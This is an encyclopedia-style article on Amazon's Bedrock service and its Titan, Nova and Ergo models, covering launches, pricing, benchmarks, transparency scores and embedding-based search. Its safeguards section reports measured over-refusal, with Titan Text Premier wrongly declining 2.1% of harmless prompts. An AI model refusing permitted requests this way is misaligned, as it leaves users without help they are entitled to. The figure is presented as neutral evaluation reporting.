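# Amazon Bedrock and the Titan models: Amazon's 2023 entry into generative AI

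## Bedrock: from the April 2023 announcement to general release

Amazon Bedrock is a service that lets businesses use AI models from Amazon and other companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced Bedrock on April 13, 2023, together with Titan, Amazon's own family of models. Titan began with a model that writes text and a model that turns text into numbers for search. An image generator followed in November 2023. Bedrock opened to all AWS customers on September 28, 2023. By late 2026, it offered models from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI.

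### Background

AWS rents out storage, databases and processing power, so companies can pay for what they use instead of buying machines. Amazon counted more than 240 such services in 2023. AWS was the largest business of its kind, but its lead had begun to narrow. Its share of the cloud market fell from 40.8% in 2020 to 38.9% in 2021, while Microsoft's rose from 19.7% to 21.1%, according to figures from the research firm Gartner reported by Bove (2023) in *Amazon is taking on Google and Microsoft with its own generative A.I*.

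A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on very broad data and that other people can use for many purposes. Older machine learning systems mostly did one job each, such as classifying images or forecasting sales, but a single foundation model can draft a blog post, solve a math problem and answer questions about a document. Few companies can afford to make one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in a CNBC interview which Bove quotes that the really good ones "take billions of dollars to train and many years", and that most companies would rather not go through that.

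OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made generative AI famous and reached 100 million users within two months. Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion. OpenAI ran its software in Microsoft's data centers, so businesses that wanted OpenAI's models now had a reason to consider Microsoft, AWS's closest cloud competitor. Observers widely saw AWS as a laggard, according to Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023), because it had neither a hit product nor a prominent exclusive partner.

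### The announcement of April 13, 2023

Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for data and machine learning, introduced Bedrock in a post on the AWS machine learning blog. The service would offer models from four companies through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. AI21 Labs supplied Jurassic-2, a family of language models that could write in Spanish, French, German and several other languages. Anthropic supplied Claude, a language model for conversation and work with documents, and Stability AI supplied Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Amazon supplied the two Titan models.

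In his annual letter to shareholders, published the same day, Jassy wrote that large language models, the foundation models that work with text, were "core to setting Amazon up to invent in every area of our business", and promised to keep investing substantially in them. The South China Morning Post's *Amazon joins ChatGPT race with its own generative AI service called Bedrock* pointed out that Amazon had announced no chatbot to compete with those of Microsoft and Google. Amazon was selling to companies that build software.

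The Wall Street Journal described the strategy as that of a "neutral platform". Adam Selipsky, then the head of AWS, told the paper that customers would need many models for different purposes and that it was "unlikely that any one model is going to serve all customers". This belief was convenient for a company that had no leading model of its own, but it was also a bet on the market. If one developer had stayed far ahead of the rest, a service offering other developers' models would have been worth little.

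### How Bedrock works

A customer first turns on access to the models it wants, which it can try on a web page, and then sends requests from its own software. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Is Now Generally Available* (2023), the AWS developer advocate Antje Barth gives an example. Her request names a model, AI21's Jurassic-2 Ultra, and includes the opening of a knock-knock joke as the prompt. It also sets a maximum length of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and a "temperature" of 0.7, which controls how random the reply is. Bedrock runs the model on Amazon's machines and returns the text either all at once or piece by piece as the model produces it. The industry calls this arrangement "serverless" because the customer doesn't rent or maintain a server.

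To change models, the customer puts a different name in the request, but it may have to make other changes too. Barth notes that the prompt format varies with the model and its maker, and that the models' settings overlap but are not identical. The models also differ in their context window, the amount of text that a model can handle at once. In September 2023 Claude's was 100,000 tokens and that of Meta's Llama 2 was 4,000, so a program that fed long contracts to Claude could not simply switch to Llama 2. The common interface still saved customers from signing up with each developer and running each model.

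Customers pay by use, per input and output token for text models and per image for image models. A company with heavy, steady traffic can instead reserve capacity, which AWS calls provisioned throughput, by committing to a term.

A customer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. Sivasubramanian gave the example of a marketing manager at a fashion retailer who needs advertising text for a new line of handbags. The manager gives Bedrock some of the best taglines from past campaigns, each with its product description. These pairs are the labeled examples, with the description as the input and the tagline as a good output. Bedrock makes a separate copy of the chosen model that only this customer can access, and trains that copy on the pairs, leaving the original model unchanged. The fine-tuned model then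 writes text for advertisements and social media posts about the new handbags.

AWS said that as few as 20 examples would be enough to fine-tune a model. It published no test of that figure, and its handbag campaign was a hypothetical example. Twenty good taglines may well teach a model a house style, but a task with many exceptions would presumably need more.

The private copy was central to AWS's promises about data. Businesses feared that a rival might benefit if their documents went into a shared model. In April, AWS promised that it would use none of a customer's data to train the original models, that it would encrypt all of the data, and that the data would not leave the customer's virtual private cloud, a walled-off section of AWS's network. In more detailed terms at general release, AWS promised not to use prompts, replies or fine-tuned models to improve the service, and never to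 share them with the outside companies whose models it sold. AWS also changed its wording on location, now promising that data would stay in the Region (one of its geographic groups of data centers) that processed the request, and that customers could set up a private connection from their own virtual networks.

### The limited preview

Hardly anyone could use Bedrock on the day AWS announced it, because it was in limited preview, open only to customers the company admitted. Two other products in the same post reached general availability that day, so any customer could use them. These were CodeWhisperer, an assistant for programmers, and new rented servers built on Amazon's own AI chips. The Titan models were further behind than Bedrock. A few customers were trying them, and AWS said that wider access would come "in the coming months".

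The post quoted one customer, Coda, which makes software for shared documents. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said Coda could add generative AI quickly because its data was already on AWS. The other companies in the post were software firms that hoped to build on Bedrock and consultancies preparing to help clients with it.

The post gave neither prices for Bedrock nor a date for its general release. Outsiders had little basis for judging the service, since they had only one customer's account of it and couldn't try it without AWS's approval.

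By July thousands of customers had tried Bedrock, Sivasubramanian said, naming Sony, the airline Ryanair and the insurer Sun Life, according to Reuters' *Amazon has drawn thousands to try its AI service* (2023). He said general release would come "soon" but would not give a date. AWS first wanted to deal with cost allocation, which shows a large company what each department spent, and controls for big organizations, both ordinary requirements for corporate software. The count of thousands came from AWS and covered trials, which cost customers little. It did not show how many customers had used Bedrock in a product.

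That month, AWS also added the Canadian startup Cohere as a model supplier and previewed agents, programs in which a model carries out a task such as booking a flight.

### General release and the Anthropic deal

Bedrock became generally available on September 28, 2023, in two AWS Regions, Virginia and Oregon. AWS had added Tokyo by October 10. Customers could use language models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Cohere. Several other parts of the offer, including some models, were not ready. Most of those models arrived within about two months, Amazon (2023) reported in November.

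| Part of Bedrock | On September 28, 2023 | By the end of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Titan Embeddings (text into numbers for search) | Generally available | Generally available |
| Titan Text (Amazon's language models) | Limited preview | Generally available |
| Stable Diffusion XL (images, from Stability AI) | Preview | Version 1.0 available |
| Llama 2, two sizes (language models from Meta) | Promised | Both sizes available |

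Titan Embeddings was therefore the only Titan model open to all customers on the day of the release. The text-generation model, Amazon's closest competitor to OpenAI's models, was still in limited preview more than five months after its announcement.

Amazon's documents differed on whether Llama 2 was already available on Bedrock. In a short notice, AWS (2023) described Bedrock as the first managed service to offer the model, as though customers could already use it. Barth wrote on the same day that it would be available "soon", and Amazon's press release said "in the next few weeks". The later availability notice supports Barth and the press release.

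The press release named many more customers than the April post, though they were at very different stages. The sportswear company adidas had built a tool that answered its engineers' questions from an internal knowledge base, and the drug maker Merck had built tools for market research and for finding information in its own records. The British bank NatWest was still experimenting. The builder Takenaka planned an application for searching construction law, and the PGA TOUR described future uses in golf coverage. Amazon chose these customers and published their praise, so their accounts are evidence of use but little evidence of quality. The clearest number from that week came from the travel publisher Lonely Planet, which said it had cut the cost of generating itineraries by nearly 80% with Anthropic's Claude 2 on Bedrock.

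Three days before the release, on September 25, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. McKay's *Amazon Announces Strategic Collaboration with Anthropic* reports that the first payment was $1.25 billion. Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider and agreed to train its future models on Amazon's chips. It also committed to offering those models on Bedrock, where AWS customers would get early access to features for customizing them.

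The deal gave AWS the prominent partner it had lacked, although not an exclusive one. Fortune reported that Google had already invested almost $400 million in Anthropic. The deal also complicated the idea of a neutral platform, because Amazon had gained a financial interest in which model customers chose. They could still choose among Amazon's own models, those of Anthropic, which Amazon now partly owned, and competing models from AI21, Cohere and Meta.

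By April 2026 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. It then added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if commercial milestones were met. In turn, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon's total reached $18 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), citing a quarterly filing.

### Bedrock in late 2026

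OpenAI, whose tie to Microsoft had put AWS on the defensive in 2023, now sells its models through Bedrock. In its third-quarter results of October 29, 2026, Amazon (2026) listed several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 among the latest additions, along with new models from Anthropic, the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Bedrock also carries models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and NVIDIA. Amazon still makes its own models too. In December it released Ergo, the first of them with weights that anyone can download, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*.

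AWS also removes models from the catalogue. Under the rules in its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which cover models launched before September 7, 2026, a model stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months before its end of life, the date after which requests to it fail. At least six months before that date, AWS is supposed to move the model from "Active" to "Legacy" status, which closes it to new customers and new fine-tuning jobs. AWS does not move existing customers to a newer model, so they have to change their own software before the end-of-life date. A retailer with a private copy for handbag advertising would eventually have to train another copy on a newer model.

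The notice can be shorter than the rule suggests. AWS's table lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as Legacy in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore from October 10, 2026, and its end of life there as November 13, about five weeks later.

Amazon's promise about customer data has stayed essentially the same since 2023. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), model makers have no access to customers' content, and neither they nor AWS train models on it. The same announcement, dated December 2, 2026, says that customers who must keep data on their own premises can now run Claude through Bedrock on equipment that AWS installs and operates in their data centers.

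Amazon said that thousands of customers had tried Bedrock by July 2023, and in April 2024 it reported tens of thousands of organizations as customers. Two years later, by its count, more than 100,000 customers were running Claude models on the service. Amazon also said that Bedrock processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all earlier years combined. In the third quarter, token volume was nearly 17 times that of a year before, and spending by Fortune 500 companies was nearly seven times as high. Amazon didn't publish the amounts behind either multiple. The token figure covers all customers and the spending figure only the Fortune 500, so the gap between them doesn't prove that tokens became cheaper.

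AWS as a whole took in $46.0 billion in that quarter, 39% more than a year earlier. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history and said that it could become as large as EC2, its core virtual-server rental service. His reasoning was much the same as Selipsky's in April 2023. Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and most customers to use several of them.

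## Titan Text: Amazon's own language models and how they compared

Titan Text, Amazon's own language model family on Bedrock, grew to four models between April 2023 and May 2024. Amazon promoted their price and suitability for ordinary business tasks. When it published test scores for the most capable model, it compared them with those of similarly priced rivals. Amazon released Titan's successor, the Nova family, in December 2024 and has since cut that back too.

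### The four models

The first text model, which a few customers were trying in April 2023, had the identifier "amazon.titan-tg1-large" on Bedrock, and AWS later listed it as Titan Text Large. Like the models that followed, it was a general tool for drafting, summarizing, extracting information and answering questions. Thompson (2023), in *Amazon Titan TG-1*, called details about the model "scarce" and listed unconfirmed figures of 200 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and 4 trillion training tokens.

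Titan Text Lite and Titan Text Express became available to all customers on November 29, 2023. AWS (2023) presented Lite as the fastest model in the family and a cheaper choice for English-language work such as summaries and advertising copy. It also recommended Lite for fine-tuning. Express was for open-ended writing, chat and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Express worked best in English and supported more than 100 other languages in preview.

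Lite had a context window of 4,096 tokens and Express one of 8,192, according to AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator, Multimodal Embeddings, and Text models are now available*. The prompt and the reply share this window. AWS counted about six characters to a Titan token, roughly an English word and the space after it, so Lite could handle around 4,000 words. In the same post, Barth asked Express for a short email urging colleagues to organize a live stream. The four-paragraph result began "I hope this email finds you well", and Barth wrote that she could send it right away.

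Titan Text Premier followed on May 7, 2024, at first only in AWS's Virginia Region. Its context window was 32,000 tokens, four times that of Express but less than a third of what Anthropic's Claude had offered on Bedrock the previous September. AWS aimed Premier at RAG and agents because customers had named RAG as a key part of the applications they were building (AWS, 2024). AWS trained the model on the prompt formats that Bedrock's document-search and agent tools used. This gave customers who already used those tools a reason to choose Premier that had little to do with its general ability.

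AWS also promised to cover customers, without a cap, if a third party claimed that the output of a generally available Titan model infringed its intellectual property. For a company worried about copyright lawsuits, that could matter more than a small difference in benchmark scores.

### Safeguards

Amazon said it removed harmful content from the Titan models' training data, built the models to reject inappropriate requests, and filtered their outputs. *Amazon Titan Text Premier*, an AWS "service card" (a public document on a model's purpose, testing and limits), explains in more detail how these safeguards worked in that model.

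AWS writes in the card that it trained Premier on "curated" data from licensed, proprietary, open-source and public sources, but doesn't say what it removed. It then trained the model further on labeled examples and on people's judgments of its replies, to bring its behavior closer to AWS's aims. A filter checks each customer's prompt before it reaches the model. The system adds any documents the customer's application has retrieved, the model writes a reply, and another filter checks the reply before the customer receives it.

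Premier is supposed to respond to a question about how to build a bomb by saying that it can't provide information on the subject. AWS made an exception for questions about material the customer supplies, which can contain anything the customer needs. For example, a company could presumably have Premier summarize abusive messages, even though Premier would not write them.

A strict filter blocks more harmful replies but also refuses more harmless prompts, so AWS measured both kinds of error. On its own mix of harmless and hostile prompts, Premier gave harmful responses 0.68% of the time and wrongly declined to give a direct answer to 2.1% of the harmless prompts. The prompts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Premier's accuracy was 72% on CivilComments, a public collection of online comments that people have labeled by type of abuse. AWS said Premier performed well on this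 test but gave no other model's score for comparison.

### What the service card reports

AWS tested Premier with automated benchmarks, human judges and red-teaming, in which skilled testers try to provoke bad output. Each round of red-teaming and repairs reduced "highly undesired" replies by a modest 3.5% on average, but AWS did not give the starting rate.

Premier correctly answered 90% of the yes/no questions in BoolQ, a public test set. When it was given documents to work from (RAG), 85% of its answers were correct, 94% were faithful to those documents, and 89% of its citations were accurate. That error rate would be more tolerable in a first draft than in a customer's bank instructions.

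AWS tested the model as an agent in 176 complex conversations. Each required up to ten actions, such as calling a company's booking system, and up to nine pieces of information from the user. Premier reached the goal in 84% of them. AWS also used a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers about age, sex, race and other traits. Premier's accuracy was 91%, and its bias score on the ambiguous questions was 4.6%, on a scale from -100% to 100% where zero is neutral.

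AWS acknowledges in the card that Titan models can make errors. Asked how many integers are bigger than -1 and smaller than -10, a model may confidently answer eight, when there are none. Asked about "Nellan Mollan", a name AWS invented, it may describe a Swedish artist and designer. The models give no confidence score with their answers, so the customer has to work out which ones to trust.

AWS released Premier for English only. The model could translate if asked, but AWS had designed its safety features for English. Premier was not meant to give medical, legal or financial advice, and AWS suggested that customers who needed facts from a particular field or period supply them through RAG.

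AWS recommended narrower uses. One example in the card is writing a catalog description of kitchen garbage bags. The prompt lists the brand, capacity, dimensions and other features, and the model turns them into a short paragraph. AWS then checks that the paragraph is consistent with the facts, includes everything important, is inoffensive and reads well. It ranks factual errors as the most damaging because a wrong description leads to refunds. The example is a sensible guide to testing a model, although AWS attributes it to Express in a document about Premier.

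### What Amazon disclosed and withheld

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, created by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scored AI developers on whether they had disclosed 100 kinds of information about how they built their main model, how it worked and how people used it. In October 2023, Amazon scored 12 out of 100 for Titan Text, the lowest of ten companies, according to Silicon Republic's *Leading AI models are lacking in transparency, report claims*. Meta scored highest, with 54 for Llama 2. OpenAI scored 48, and Google scored 40 for PaLM 2.

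Titan failed the indicator for data size, which covers how much data the developer used in training. It also failed two indicators that no company met, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). One covered a way for people harmed by a model to seek redress, and the other covered outside assessments of the developer's efforts to reduce harm.

Amazon spokesperson Nathan Strauss objected to the researchers' assessment, telling Axios that it was "premature" to gauge Titan's transparency while the model was still in private preview. The objection had some merit, since companies often publish documentation when a product opens to everyone. But Amazon had already been promoting Titan for six months, and it could have disclosed the size of the training data without opening the model to anyone.

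Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gave Amazon a score of 41, up 29 points from the 2023 edition. Amazon no longer had the lowest score, but it was still well below the average of 58 among 14 developers, and the best developer scored 85. The researchers had searched for the information themselves in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024, so the rise reflects Amazon's answers to direct questions as well as its public documents.

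Developers in general remained secretive about the copyright status and licensing of their data and any personal information in it. Amazon's card for Premier, published the same month, fits that pattern, naming broad types of source rather than particular datasets. AWS also declined to define a cutoff date for the training data.

### How Titan compared with its rivals

Amazon published Premier's test scores when it released the model in May 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Premier scored 70.4%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and slightly below Google's Gemini Pro 1.0. The table lists the tests for which Amazon included at least one rival's score.

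| Test | Titan Text Premier | Gemini Pro 1.0 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 70.4 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 92.6 | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| DROP (reasoning about a text) | 77.9 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (multistep reasoning) | 73.7 | 75.0 | Not published |
| ARC-Challenge (common sense) | 85.8 | Not published | 85.2 |

Premier compares well with these models, particularly on HellaSwag and DROP, but the test conditions were not always equal. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, Premier was given five worked examples before answering and GPT-3.5 was given 25. AWS had also picked the rivals as "price-comparable", which left out OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which AWS itself was selling on Bedrock. The scores support Amazon's claim that Premier was competitive for its price, but don't show that it was close to the best models of 2024.

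In an outside comparison, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, tested 13 models available on Bedrock, including Titan Text Lite, Express and Premier, on checking links between requirements in the car industry. A car's electronics record a fault code when they detect a fault, such as an expected message that never arrives. Engineers write a broad requirement for when this should happen, then a detailed one for the system, and link the two. Some links are wrong, and a company can spend weeks each year checking them by hand.

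The researchers had 2,132 such links. People had confirmed that 1,913 were valid and 219 were invalid. The researchers asked each model a yes-or-no question: did the detailed requirement correctly cover the message or signal in the broad one? In the first round, the prompt contained no examples.

Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because a model could score about 90% by always answering yes. The researchers therefore emphasized a measure called macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision (how many of the links that a model calls valid really are) with recall (how many of the valid links it finds):

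F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for valid and invalid links. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 58.75%. Titan Text Lite, the smallest and cheapest of the three Titan Text models, came second with 50.31%. Express was eighth with 39.96%, and Premier was tenth with 20.58%.

Premier did badly because it rejected nearly every link, including 87% of the valid ones and 89% of the invalid ones. Lite was more inclined to accept links and accepted about three quarters of the valid ones. Its second place is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering yes would have earned a macro-F1 of about 47%. With prompts to reason step by step, Lite fell to sixth place and Premier stayed tenth.

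Adding examples to the prompt made far more difference. With 16, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 92.75%. Niu and colleagues left all the Titan models out of that round because, they wrote, the models could handle only 8,000 tokens. That was Express's limit, and Lite's was lower. But AWS's *Amazon Titan Text models* lists a limit of 32,000 for Premier, so it might have had room for the examples. The study is good evidence that Titan trailed Claude without examples on this one task, but it doesn't show how much Premier would have improved with them.

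Amazon responded to rankings by arguing that price and fit with the task matter more. Larger models cost more to run, so AWS advised customers to use the smallest model that did their job acceptably and to test it on their own material. It also noted that general benchmarks ignore cost and what a customer might gain by fine-tuning. The car study partly supports this argument, since Amazon's cheapest model beat its most expensive one. For a retailer that needs thousands of plain product descriptions, a cheap model that makes few mistakes may well be the better purchase. The argument is weaker for difficult work, where checking and correcting a poor answer can cost more than using a better model.

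### From Titan to Nova

Amazon introduced Nova in December 2024, seven months after Titan Text Premier. It reused the "Premier" name for Nova Premier, which AWS billed as its most capable model yet. AWS was still selling on price. An engineer at Slack, an early customer, said that Nova Premier cost nearly half as much as other leading models in Slack's tests, according to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Debuts ‘Most Capable Model Yet’ Amazon Nova Premier*.

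MMLU scores are a poor guide to how much Amazon improved between Titan Text Premier and Nova Premier, because Titan Text Premier saw five examples before answering, while Amazon gave Nova Premier none and had it reason step by step. Context windows are easier to compare. Nova 2 Lite, which AWS launched on December 2, 2025 as a low-cost model for document processing and customer support, can handle a million tokens, nearly 250 times as many as Titan Text Lite could two years earlier. It also accepts images and video.

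AWS retired the first Titan text model, Titan Text Large. AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists it as Legacy from February 8, 2025, with an end-of-life date of October 27, 2025. Neither that schedule nor AWS's November 2026 list of retired models gives dates for Titan Text Lite, Express or Premier.

### Amazon's reputation for trailing

Even after Amazon released its newer models, AWS was still "widely perceived as trailing its tech peers in AI", according to a Bloomberg report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in November 2025 under the title *Amazon's AWS shows signs of weakness as competitors charge ahead*. The reporters had interviewed analysts, customers and 23 current and former AWS employees.

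Part of their explanation was how Amazon organized its research. When ChatGPT appeared, teams in AWS, the retail business and the group behind the Alexa voice assistant were training their own models, and some of the work overlapped. Amazon did not put most of its advanced model development under one executive, Rohit Prasad, until 2023. It had also passed up an early chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because AWS disliked paying for technology it thought it could build itself, a belief that also led to Titan.

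Customers' opinions were mixed. Pete Schwab, a former Amazon employee, chose Google to host his startup partly for the quality of its own AI models. The writing-software company Grammarly said that Bedrock did not meet its needs on price and other points. Jentic, another startup, found AWS easier to start with and to grow on. An Amazon spokesperson replied that AWS led the cloud market "by a wide margin". In the quoted reply, the spokesperson pointed to customers' response to Bedrock, two other AI services and Amazon's chips, but did not mention Titan or Nova.

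This judgment was about Amazon's models and its pace, but the business itself was growing. AWS's revenue had risen 20% in the previous quarter, and Bedrock, which also sold access to other developers' models, was widely seen as its most successful AI product.

### The 2026 cutback

In July 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was scaling back much of Nova. The affected models were Nova Premier, Nova 2 Omni, the video generator Nova Reel and the image generator Nova Canvas. Employees said they were in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning they were maintained but received little new development, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Amazon reportedly continued work on Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic and two tools for building custom models and automating web browsers.

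Constantin (2026) wrote in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that existing customers would still have support. For some models that support was short, because AWS had already scheduled end of life for Nova Premier on September 14 and for Reel and Canvas on September 30, though it had set no date for Omni.

Amazon moved the resources to a group, Frontier Model Research, under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined through a 2024 deal with the robotics startup Covariant. The group was to build one new flagship model instead of the broad range of models. Amazon had already closed a separate AI lab and cut jobs.

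Ergo, the open-weight model that Amazon presented in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and is built for software engineering and long tasks. Amazon says it ranks first or second on several internal and public benchmarks and runs twice as fast as comparable models (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). Customers can fine-tune it and build it into their own products. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy told Herrera that Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

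## Titan Embeddings: turning text into numbers for search

Titan's embedding models turn text or images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which software can use to find material with a similar meaning. Amazon released the original text model in September 2023, followed by a model that also handles images and then a cheaper text model. An outside test in 2023 ranked the original below OpenAI's equivalent and several free models. Amazon has since withdrawn Titan's text generators from Bedrock but kept the embedding models.

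### Searching by meaning

A keyword search looks for the words in the query, so it works badly when people use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things. The documentation of the database company PingCAP gives an example with five short sentences that all contain "Java". Two are about the programming language, two about coffee and one about the Indonesian island. The query is "How to start learning Java programming?" A crude program that counted shared words would rank the sentence about the island first, because it also contains "to". A search by meaning should favor the two sentences about the language, although neither contains "programming".

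An embedding model learns to give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that there are hundreds of them and people usually can't say what any single one stands for.

Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop, "Can I return worn shoes?" One passage on the shop's website tells customers that they may send back used footwear within 30 days. Another lists the shoes that come in wide sizes. An embedding model might produce these numbers:

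| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Question about returning worn shoes | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Passage on sending back used footwear | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Passage on wide sizes | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

A common way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when each is drawn as an arrow:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. All three arrows here have a length of 1, so the division changes nothing:

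Question and used footwear: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

Question and wide sizes: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

Arrows that point in exactly the same direction score 1. The software therefore returns the passage on used footwear, even though only the passage on wide sizes contains the word "shoes".

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Amazon promoted Titan Embeddings largely for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A text model can draw only on its training data and its prompt, so it can't accurately answer questions about a shop's returns policy unless someone supplies the policy.

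In advance, the shop's software splits the documents into passages, sends each passage to the embedding model, and stores the resulting numbers and the text in a vector database, which is built to find similar lists of numbers quickly. It repeats this only for new or changed documents.

When a customer asks about worn shoes, the software sends the question to the same embedding model. The database compares the resulting embedding with the stored ones and returns the text of the closest passages. The software then puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and a text model writes the answer.

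The text model receives words rather than embeddings, so it can come from a different company. Amazon presented Titan Embeddings in September 2023 as a way to extend "any FM" (foundation model) with a customer's own data. The shop could use Titan to find its returns policy and Anthropic's Claude to explain it. At first, most Bedrock customers who chose Titan Embeddings had to combine it with another company's text model, because Titan's text models were still in limited preview.

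The shop would find it much harder to replace the embedding model than the text model. Switching from Claude to another text model might mean rewriting some prompts, but switching embedding models would mean processing every document again, because the new model uses different coordinates. Since Titan is available only on Bedrock, a customer with a large collection of Titan embeddings has a reason to stay there, whichever text model it prefers.

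RAG also fails if the search misses a fact the answer needs. *The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) gives the example of a question about the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*. The composer is Vivaldi, he was born in Venice, and the bridge is the Rialto. A passage about the Rialto may mention neither Vivaldi nor *Scanderbeg*, so its embedding may not be close to the question's. If the software finds only two of the three facts, the text model may give a confident wrong answer.

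### The original text model and V2

The original model returned 1,536 numbers for each text, from a single word to a long document. It accepted up to 8,192 tokens and supported more than 25 languages. In its April 2023 announcement, Amazon said that product search on its shopping site used a similar model, among others. This suggested that the technique worked, but it didn't show customers how well Titan itself performed.

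Although the token limit allows about a dozen pages of English, AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Embeddings models* (2026) recommends splitting documents into paragraphs or sections for search. A single embedding of a staff handbook would represent holidays, expenses and parental leave together, so it may be a poor match for a question about any one of them.

AWS released Titan Text Embeddings V2 on April 30, 2024, letting customers choose lists of 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers. In *Amazon Titan Text Embeddings V2 now available in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS reported how much accuracy the shorter lists kept. The storage figures below assume four bytes per number, so a million passages at 1,536 numbers each take about 6.1 GB.

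| Numbers per passage | Storage for a million passages | Accuracy compared with V2 at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 (original model) | 6.1 GB | Not published |
| 1,024 (V2) | 4.1 GB | 100% |
| 512 (V2) | 2.0 GB | About 99% |
| 256 (V2) | 1.0 GB | About 97% |

V2's shortest list takes up 83% less space than the original model's list. The difference hardly matters for a million passages, which would fit on a phone either way. For 100 million, it cuts the total from 614 GB to 102 GB, and the database also has fewer numbers to compare in each search.

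V2 also cost less, at $0.02 per million tokens instead of $0.10. AWS's *Get started with Amazon Titan Text Embeddings V2* gives the example of a customer switching to V2 with 100 million passages of 1,000 tokens each. Processing the passages again costs $2,000. At 100,000 searches a day, the lower price saves $240 a month, which covers that cost in eight to nine months.

That example assumes each search is also 1,000 tokens long, which is closer to the length of an essay than a question. At 20 tokens a search, the saving falls to $4.80 a month, and the customer would need about 35 years to recover the $2,000. For a customer who mostly runs short searches, storage savings, which AWS left out of the calculation, or better results would have to justify switching.

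AWS trained V2 on more than 100 languages but optimized it for English. AWS warns that searches across languages, such as a German query over Korean documents, give worse results.

### Text and images in one space

Titan Multimodal Embeddings, which AWS released on November 29, 2023, gives text and images coordinates in the same space, so a shopper could type "red canvas shoes" and find a photograph that has no caption. The shopper could also search with a photograph, either alone or with text, such as a picture of a shoe with the words "in blue".

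In her launch post for AWS, Antje Barth gave Titan Multimodal Embeddings a generated picture of a green iguana and the text "Green iguana on tree branch" and received one embedding for both. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers by default, but customers can choose a shorter one. Text must be in English, and the limit was 128 tokens at launch and is 256 according to AWS's *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 model*, so the model suits captions and search phrases better than long documents.

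Customers can fine-tune this model, but not Titan's text embedding models. Fine-tuning takes between 1,000 and 500,000 captioned images. AWS suggested that a manufacturer could use its own pictures and descriptions of parts, because a general model may not distinguish one company's brackets from another's.

### Schmid's comparison

Soon after the original text embedding model was released, Philipp Schmid (2023), in *Amazon Bedrock*, tested it on eight of the more than 50 datasets in MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark). Running all of them was impractical because Bedrock then accepted only one document per request. Even the eight took about three weeks and cost about $150. At the time, Schmid worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and the public MTEB leaderboard.

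Five of the eight tests involved search. They covered web searches, questions with answers in Wikipedia, research on COVID-19, evidence for scientific claims, and counterarguments to a given argument. The other three involved ranking related scientific papers, sorting bank customers' questions by purpose, and spotting product reviews that describe something that didn't happen.

| Model | Average score | Numbers per text | Input limit (tokens) | Cost per million tokens |
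|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base (open) | 74.35 | 768 | 512 | $0.0008 |
| bge-large (open) | 74.18 | 1,024 | 512 | $0.0020 |
| gte-large (open) | 71.76 | 1,024 | 512 | $0.0020 |
| OpenAI Ada | 69.72 | 1,536 | 8,191 | $0.1000 |
| Titan Embeddings | 66.01 | 1,536 | 8,192 | $0.1000 |

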